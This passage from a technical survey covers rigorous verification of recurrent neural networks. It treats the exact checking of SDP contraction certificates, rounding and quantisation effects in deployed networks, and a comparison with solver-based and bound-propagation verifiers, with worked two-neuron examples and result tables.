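For a firing-rate network with 340 neurons, $s = 680$, and $c$ is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ if the diagonal entries are near 1, so the test needs very little margin. If the entries of $M$ are rounded, interval arithmetic can bound their errors by some $\delta$, and subtracting a further $s\delta$ from the diagonal accounts for these errors. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) also uses interval arithmetic for the factorisation, and notes that such a test can only confirm matrices that are definite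 "enough".

### The two-neuron certificate by hand

The certificate from the section on slope bounds has $P$ with rows (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), $Q = 0.8\,I$ and $\rho^2 = 0.78$. These are already short decimals, so the remaining work is the factorisation. Write the differences in the basis $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$:

$$\Delta h = x\,(1,1) + y\,(1,-1), \qquad \Delta w = p\,(1,-1) + q\,(1,1).$$

Because $W$ swaps these two directions, $x$ interacts only with $p$, and $y$ only with $q$. Half the quadratic form in the LMI is therefore

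$$\big(-1.092\,x^2 + 2.08\,xp - p^2\big) + \big(-0.468\,y^2 - 0.48\,yq - 0.2\,q^2\big).$$

The brackets correspond to the two blocks from that section, with determinants 0.0104 and 0.036. Completing the square in each bracket turns the expression into

$$-(p - 1.04\,x)^2 - 0.0104\,x^2 - 0.2\,(q + 1.2\,y)^2 - 0.18\,y^2 ,$$

which is never positive. Every number here is an exact decimal, so this identity is a complete proof of the LMI. It is also an $LDL^\top$ factorisation, with 1, 0.0104, 0.2 and 0.18 as the entries of $D$. A program that works in the original coordinates obtains 0.78, 0.655, 0.043 and 0.017 instead, which are also all positive.

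The smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is about 0.005, so rounding $P$ and $Q$ to four decimals could not have spoiled the proof.

The optimal certificate for this network, with $\rho = 0.8$, has no margin, and it is false for the network as stored because binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.8 exactly. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.800000012, and the nearest double-precision number is also slightly above 0.8. With ReLU, the switching inputs from the earlier section then multiply differences by that stored value at each step. The gain bound $\gamma = 5$ has the same weakness, but the same $P$ and $Q$ satisfy the gain LMI with some margin when $\gamma = 5.01$.

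### Verified solvers and problems without a margin

Jansson and colleagues automate the first step of this procedure. Their software, VSDP, uses interval arithmetic to compute the LMI matrix for the solver's answer, then rigorously bounds the matrix's eigenvalues. If the bound has the wrong sign, VSDP tightens the constraint, solves again and repeats the check.

VSDP proved that the LMI had a strictly feasible solution in all 85 SDPLIB problems, including the ill-posed ones. The check typically took 4.5% of the solver's time. For a problem with a $1001 \times 1001$ matrix, the solver took about an hour and the check took 45 seconds. On the ill-posed problems, VSDP failed to bound how much better another solution could be, but a stability certificate does not need that bound.

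VSDP needs a reasonably good approximate solution from the solver. For one problem with an optimal value of −0.5, VSDP computed a nearly exact rigorous bound from SDPT3's approximate solution (Jansson 2006, *VSDP*). Another solver, SDPA, gave a warning and returned −0.85 for the same problem and 0.70 for its dual. VSDP could not prove anything from those results without extra information.

Polynomial certificates are harder to check because they contain equations. A sum-of-squares proof writes a polynomial as $p = z^\top G z$, with monomials in $z$ and $G$ positive semidefinite, and every coefficient must match exactly. If the solver returns a $G$ for which the coefficients of $z^\top G z$ differ from those of $p$ by at most $\delta$, some matrix that gives $p$ exactly differs from $G$ by at most $\delta$ in each entry. Proving that $G - s\delta I$ is positive semidefinite, where $s$ is the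 number of rows of $G$, proves that this exact matrix is too. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, found earlier verified tools often inadequate for invariants. They propose *padding*, which adds this margin to the constraints given to the solver.

Sometimes no margin can exist. The decrease of a Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, so if $z$ contains the constant monomial 1, the corresponding diagonal entry of $G$ must be zero and $G$ cannot be positive definite. Leaving that monomial out removes this obstacle, but *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (Monniaux, 2009) shows that reducing systems of polynomial inequalities to SDPs generally produces problems of this kind.

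Rounding to an exact solution can still work in these cases. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) uses a continued fraction to turn a numerical result of 0.41667 into 5/12, then checks the invariant symbolically. Rounding to rational numbers fails if every solution is irrational. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, x)$ and $(x, 2)$ and the matrix with rows $(2x, 2)$ and $(2, x)$ are both positive semidefinite only when $x = \sqrt2$. For such problems, *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) uses the approximate solution to construct polynomial equations that can certify an exact one nearby. *SPECTRA* (Henrion, Naldi and Safey El Din) solves small LMIs entirely in exact arithmetic.

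### Proof assistants

The checking program may also contain mistakes. A proof assistant reduces this risk by having a small, trusted kernel check every step of a formal proof. Martin-Dorel and Roux built ValidSDP for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The tool calls an ordinary SDP solver and then verifies the result with the floating-point Cholesky test, which is proved correct in Coq. A solver error can make the proof fail, but it cannot cause a false statement to be accepted.

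ValidSDP took about eight minutes to prove a degree-12 loop-invariant condition in four variables, which none of the four other tools in the comparison proved. Verification inside Coq commonly made the whole process 10 to 50 times slower, mostly because Coq had to emulate floating-point arithmetic. Since 2020, Coq has been able to use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Roux reports makes individual operations about a hundred times faster. Once its numbers are fixed, an LMI is the condition that a quadratic polynomial is never negative, so the same method applies to the certificates here.

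A fully formal certificate also needs the theorem that connects the LMI to the network's behaviour. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to prove the small-gain theorem and a Lyapunov theorem that covers discrete-time systems. It cites earlier formal proofs of LaSalle's invariance principle in Rocq and of the small-gain theorem in Isabelle/HOL. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks in Lean. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and Lean or an automated logic solver verifies them. If the check is sound, it does not matter whether a certificate came from a language model or an SDP solver.

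### Rounding in the deployed network

None of these checks covers the arithmetic the network uses when it runs. Xie and Alanwar re-verified most of their certificates in double precision with outward rounding, but they state that the certificates do not apply to a deployed single-precision network.

Contraction closes much of this gap. Suppose that the deployed network computes $\hat h_{t+1} = f(\hat h_t, u_t) + e_t$, where the rounding error $e_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in the norm of the certificate. Then

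$$|\hat h_{t+1} - h_{t+1}| \le \rho\,|\hat h_t - h_t| + \varepsilon ,$$

so if both start from the same state, they stay within $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ of each other forever.

For the two-neuron certificate, an error of at most $\eta$ in each entry per step accumulates to at most about $16\eta$ in each entry, including the conversion to and from the weighted norm. With tanh, inputs between −1 and 1, and single precision, $\eta$ is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$ if the tanh routine is accurate to one unit in the last place. Each entry of the hidden state therefore drifts by at most about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

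Rounding can keep the deployed network from contracting. Let $h_{t+1} = 0.9\,h_t$, with each result rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A state of 0.4 becomes 0.36, which rounds back to 0.4, so it never approaches a copy that rests at 0. The bound still holds, since 0.4 is less than $0.05/(1 - 0.9) = 0.5$. The rounded network also has no finite incremental gain, because an arbitrarily small input change can push a result onto the next grid point. The certified bound still applies to the rounded network once a fixed error is added.

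Rounding can remove the decay from slow channels. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, 0.999 rounds to 1, so a channel that stores this decay factor in bfloat16 does not decay. At the lower limit of about $10^{-21}$ that Humphries and Midgley certified for one Mamba model's timescales, the decay factor for $\lambda = 1$ rounds to 1 even in double precision.

### Quantised weights, approximate activations and unfinished iterations

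Quantised weights are exact fractions, so the simplest remedy is to repeat the check with the weights the device will use. If we round the two-neuron weights to multiples of 1/16, 0.8 becomes 0.8125 and the first determinant falls from 0.0104 to −0.0105. The certificate then fails, but the same $P$ and $Q$ pass with $\rho^2 = 0.79$. Networks that are contracting by construction also need this check, because software computes their weights in floating point and may quantise them later. VSDP also accepts intervals as data, so one run can cover every weight matrix within a given quantisation error.

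If the device also rounds the hidden state to multiples of 1/128, each entry changes by up to 0.0039 per step. The bound on the total error is then about 0.06, which may matter for control.

The contraction proof assumes nothing about the activation function except that its slope stays between 0 and 1, so an approximation that meets this condition needs no error bound for contraction. A piecewise-linear interpolation of tanh meets it. The polynomial $x - x^3/3$ does not, because its slope is negative for $x > 1$ and is −3 at $x = 2$. A lookup table without interpolation jumps between values, so the per-step error must include its deviation from tanh.

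In an implicit layer, the device stops iterating before it reaches the exact solution of $w = F(w)$. If $F$ contracts by a factor $\kappa$ and the last iterate satisfies $|w - F(w)| \le r$, then $w$ is within $r/(1-\kappa)$ of the solution. In the small recurrent equilibrium network from the section on construction, $w_t$ has weight 0.5 in its own equation and weight 2/3 in the next state. With ReLU, $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2/3$. Stopping at $r = 0.001$ leaves an error of up to 0.002 in $w_t$, which adds up to 0.0013 to the error in the next state, so the accumulated state error never exceeds 0.004.

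The stopping rule must test the residual $r$, because a fixed number of iterations does not bound the final error unless the starting error is also bounded. Starting each solve from the previous step's answer usually saves iterations, but it makes the unconverged $w_t$ part of the hidden state, and the original certificate does not cover this extra state. Testing the residual at every step limits the extra state's effect to the same 0.004.

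## What these certificates and solver-based verifiers can each establish

A contraction certificate holds for sequences of any length, but it does not establish whether a speech recogniser will still output "stop" when someone adds noise to a recording. Solver-based verifiers, which search for an allowed input that violates a stated condition, can check properties like this, but most can do so only for a fixed number of steps.

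### How verifiers handle the recurrence

The most direct method is to unroll the network. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this for agents controlled by ReLU networks. Its procedure is sound and complete for runs of bounded length, so with enough time it either proves the property or finds a violation. This can take a long time, because verifying a feedforward ReLU network is NP-complete and every step adds another copy of the network.

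*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids copying the network for each time step. The method looks for constants $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ such that a neuron's state after $t$ steps always lies between $\alpha_l t$ and $\alpha_u t$. Using a single copy of the network, a solver checks that if these bounds hold at one step, they also hold at the next. It treats $t$ as an extra input between 1 and a chosen maximum. A second query uses the bounds to check the property being verified.

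Such bounds usually keep growing even when the state does not. In the two-neuron network with ReLU, a zero initial state and inputs between −1 and 1, neuron 1 never exceeds 2.3, but the best bounds of this form for up to 20 steps allow values up to 31. A constant bound would suit a contracting network better and need no maximum time. The framework permits other templates, but Jacoby and colleagues implemented only the linear one.

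Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVER, a verifier for LSTMs. PROVER bounds each nonlinear operation from above and below by linear functions, then substitutes these functions backwards through the network until the output bounds depend only on the input. For a product such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, it fits a plane to sampled points by linear programming. It computes the plane's largest violation from the corners and the points where derivatives vanish, then shifts the plane by that amount so that the bound holds everywhere. It then combines several such planes, using gradient descent to optimize the bound for the property being verified.

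Other verifiers propagate sets of hidden states. If a set contains states on both sides of the point where a ReLU switches, an exact method must split the set there, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as Zhang, Shinn and colleagues discuss in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, report an exact method 10 times faster than earlier ones and an approximate method 100 to 5,000 times faster.

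*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) keeps all the pieces in one set description that has a binary variable for each ReLU that can switch. Given an unsafe region, the same description also yields every initial state that leads there after a given number of steps. Users can limit the number of binary variables. The method then relaxes all but the ReLUs whose linear relaxation would be loosest, so the result becomes an over-approximation.

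In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) begin with bound propagation and refine it where it fails. They choose a neuron at one time step whose input could be positive or negative, and consider the two cases separately. For ReLU, each case represents that neuron exactly at that step. The method then recomputes the bounds for all later steps, and the proof must succeed in both cases. It chooses which neurons to split by estimating how strongly each one influences the output.

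### Results on trained networks

| Method | Network | Steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues, linear invariants | ReLU, 2 to 8 memory units per recurrent layer | 2–20 | proved 67% of 2,850 queries | median 5.4 s, longest 95 min |
| Ryou and colleagues, linear bounds | LSTM, 32 units | 4 | certified 91% of images | 14.5 s |
| Ryou and colleagues, linear bounds | LSTM, 32 units | 7 | certified 63% of images | 32.1 s |
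| Lin and Hong, refinement | ReLU, 16 to 128 units | 8 | recovered 114 of 190 failures | slower than without refinement |
| Lin and Hong, refinement | ReLU, 16 to 128 units | 32 | recovered 51 of 200 failures | slower than without refinement |
| Zhang and Xu, exact sets | ReLU, 4 and 8 units in a control loop | 5 | computed all reachable states | not reported |

The success rates measure different things. Jacoby and colleagues tested sequences that repeat a single vector, and compared the correct speaker only with the runner-up. Their tool left the other 33% of queries undecided. Lin and Hong increased the perturbation in steps of 0.001 until plain bound propagation failed, then counted how often refinement succeeded at that size. A success may therefore mean that refinement certified a perturbation only slightly larger than plain bound propagation could.

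Longer sequences made verification harder in all three studies that varied the length. The usual reason, described in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that approximation errors accumulate over time. In Lin and Hong's tests on small LSTMs, refinement recovered 112 of 176 failures at two steps but only 42 of 200 at seven. Width had less effect on precision. With four steps, PROVER certified 95% of images for an LSTM with 128 units, though it took 52 seconds instead of 14.5.

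Accumulated approximation error can make a verifier certify smaller perturbations for early inputs than for later ones, even though a change to an early input has the most time to fade in a contracting network. When Ryou and colleagues perturbed one of seven image slices at a time, PROVER certified the smallest perturbations for the earliest slices, which they attribute to the approximation error passing through every later step. On the first slice, PROVER took 65 seconds per image in its fast version and 348 in its more precise one, compared with 2,160 for the earlier verifier POPQORN, and both versions certified larger perturbations than POPQORN did.

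Jacoby and colleagues' tool solved a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds on a smaller network, while Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. The widest network in these studies is a motion classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units, which Ryou and colleagues verified with PROVER.

None of these four studies tests a contraction or gain certificate on its networks. Zhang and Xu mention the LMI conditions of D'Amico, Revay, La Bella and their colleagues, but only as a separate line of work on stability. No published study seems to compare these certificates with solver-based verifiers on the same recurrent networks.

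### Input errors in the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network is small enough to compare the methods by hand. With ReLU and a constant input of $(-0.3, 2.3)$, it can rest at the state $(1, 1)$ with both neurons active. Suppose it starts there and each input entry may be off by up to 0.01 at every step. The table shows how far either neuron can move from 1 according to each method.

| Steps | Interval arithmetic | Invariant ellipsoid from the LMI | Exact worst case |
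|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.033 |
| 13 | 0.976 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| any number | 2.12 | 0.087 | 0.038 |

Interval arithmetic ignores the signs of the weights, so the radius of its box follows $r_{t+1} = 1.3\,r_t + 0.01$. After 13 steps the box has grown until it almost reaches zero. From then on ReLU clips it, and it settles at a width too large to be useful for most purposes. Xie and Alanwar's rotating linear example has no clipping, so its box grows forever.

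The ellipsoid gives the same bound at every length. It is looser than the intervals for up to four steps and tighter from the fifth step on.

The exact values are easy to compute because the deviations are too small to switch either neuron off, so the network is linear. Since $W^2 = -0.39\,I$, the effect of an error shrinks to 0.39 of its size every two steps, and the worst case over any number of steps is $0.01 \times 2.3/(1 - 0.39) \approx 0.038$. Bound propagation with backward substitution also finds the exact values for any fixed length, because it tracks how both neurons depend on the same earlier inputs. It would lose precision only if a neuron's input could change sign.

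### A limit that a norm bound cannot decide

Now let the network start at zero and allow any inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose a controller needs neuron 1 to stay below 2.5. It always does, because no input sequence can push neuron 1 higher than 2.3. Inputs of $(1, 1)$ at the first two steps reach this maximum, leading to the states $(1, 1)$ and $(2.3, 0)$.

No bound that uses only the Euclidean norm of the inputs can prove this, because it must cover every input with norm up to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, the largest norm in the allowed square. That includes inputs outside the square, such as about $(0.75, 1.2)$ followed by $(1.41, 0)$, which drive neuron 1 to 2.75. Interval arithmetic uses the square, but it allows 2.95 after three steps because it combines the largest values of both neurons, which cannot occur together.

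A solver can work with the exact set of inputs. Unrolled for three steps, the network has six ReLUs, each either on or off. Solving at most 64 linear programs therefore settles the question for that length. If the limit were 2.2, the solver would return the two inputs of $(1, 1)$ as a counterexample.

A classifier keeps its label as long as that label's score stays above all the others. A gain bound proves this only if the largest output change it allows is smaller than the gap between that score and the next highest. Otherwise, the label may or may not change.

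An invariant can cover all sequence lengths, which unrolling the network further cannot do. For this network, one invariant is $0.5h_1 + 0.8h_2 \le 1.3$. If it holds at one step, it also holds at the next, and the next value of neuron 1 is at most $1.3 + 1 = 2.3$. A solver can check this implication on a single step with two ReLUs, and induction extends both bounds to every length.

Finding such an invariant is the hard part, and Jacoby and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, supports specifications over unlimited runs for agents built from recurrent networks or state-space models. Blondel and colleagues proved that convergence to the origin is undecidable, so no such method can settle every question about unlimited runs.

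### What a failed attempt means

A network may have the property even when the LMI has no solution, as the two-neuron network does with the test for slopes between −1 and 1. An SDP solver may be able to prove that no suitable matrices exist, but that proof would not identify two hidden-state trajectories that fail to converge.

For a fixed sequence length, a complete solver returns either a proof or an input sequence that violates the property, unless it runs out of time. Anyone can check the sequence by running the network. Solvers can also test a claimed peak-to-peak gain, since one pair of input sequences whose outputs differ by more than the bound allows refutes it. Contraction is harder to refute this way because its definition allows distances to grow at first by an unspecified constant $K$, so a finite run can refute only a claim that specifies both $K$ and $\rho$.

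| | Contraction, gain or invariant-set certificate | Complete solver on the unrolled network | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | all sequences, sometimes with a size limit | every sequence in a stated set | every sequence in a stated set, usually close to one example |
| Length | unlimited | fixed | usually fixed |
| Properties | convergence, sensitivity, size of the state | linear conditions on inputs and outputs, such as labels and limits | mostly labels and limits |
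| Activations | any within the slope range; gated cells need extra bounds | ReLU | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and the products in LSTMs |
| Cost as width grows | polynomial, with about $n^2/2$ unknowns for $n$ neurons | exponential in the worst case | polynomial |
| Cost as length grows | none | exponential in the worst case | polynomial, but precision falls |
| Failure means | nothing about the network | undecided, if the solver runs out of time | nothing about the network |
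| Counterexample | no | yes | no |
| Arithmetic | floating-point search, then an exact check | usually floating-point | floating-point; outward rounding makes it rigorous |

Bound propagation works over a fixed length, except for the unbounded-context boxes of Xie and Alanwar. Revay and colleagues note that mixed-integer and semidefinite methods both have trouble with large networks, so neither family has a clear advantage on wide networks.

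Certificates are easier to check than solver proofs. A solver's proof that no counterexample exists depends on every case the solver examined or ruled out, and a rounding error in any of them could hide a violation.

### Contraction for the distant past, a solver for recent inputs

The two families can be combined. Contraction limits the influence of everything more than $k$ steps ago, and a solver checks the last $k$ steps.

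Let $m(h)$ measure by how much a property holds in state $h$, for example the gap between two scores or the distance to a limit. Suppose that $m$ changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance between two states in the certificate's norm. The solver analyses a window of $k$ inputs from a fixed starting state, while the true state at the beginning of the window may be up to $R$ away from it. By the truncation lemma, the two final states differ by at most $\rho^k R$. If the solver proves $m \ge \mu$ for every allowed window, the property holds for the full sequence whenever

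$$\mu > \ell\,\rho^k R .$$

Sequences shorter than $k$ need a separate check from the true initial state.

In the example with the limit of 2.5, neuron 1 never exceeds 2.3, so the margin $\mu$ is 0.2. Interval bounds show that neuron 1 stays below 3.6 and neuron 2 never exceeds 1. In the norm with contraction factor 0.8, these bounds give $R \approx 4.3$ and $\ell \approx 1.28$ for a window that starts from zero. The tail error is then at most $5.5 \times 0.8^k$, which falls below 0.2 at $k = 15$, so the solver has to handle 30 ReLUs. With a limit of 2.31, the margin is only 0.01 and the window grows to 29 steps.

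A window can be much shorter if the solver allows the starting state to be anywhere in an invariant set. The result then accounts for the past, so there is no separate tail error to add. From any state in the box that the intervals give, neuron 1 is at most 2.4 after three steps and at most 2.3 after four, so three steps and six ReLUs are enough to prove the limit of 2.5. The tail bound needed 15 steps because it uses the slowest possible rate of forgetting at every step. Contraction still guarantees that some window is long enough if the property holds with a margin.

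For a classifier, the window can be a small region around the last $k$ frames of a recording. The result then holds whatever the earlier frames contain and however many there are. None of the studies in the first table uses a contraction bound this way, so there is no evidence yet about how well it works on trained networks.

The certified contraction factor largely determines whether the window is practical. In the earlier table of window lengths, $\rho = 0.9$ requires 66 steps. On the same scale, a factor of 0.8 requires 28 and a factor of 0.5 requires 8. PROVER certified 63% of images at seven steps, and refinement recovered about a quarter of failures at 32 steps. On that evidence, a factor of 0.5 is manageable, 0.8 is feasible only for small networks and small perturbations, and 0.9 is beyond what the tools have been shown to handle, except on very small examples.

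Loose certificates make the problem worse by requiring longer windows. For the one-unit LSTM from the section on gated cells, the certified factor requires a window of 149 steps, while the actual rate near the steady state would require only 19.

For an exact solver, the number of ReLUs that can switch matters more than the total number. A network with 100 neurons has 6,600 ReLUs in a 66-step window, but most may stay on or off throughout a small region around a recorded sequence. Only nine could switch in Zhang and Xu's five-step example. But when a property must hold for all inputs, like the limit on neuron 1, almost every ReLU can switch at almost every step.
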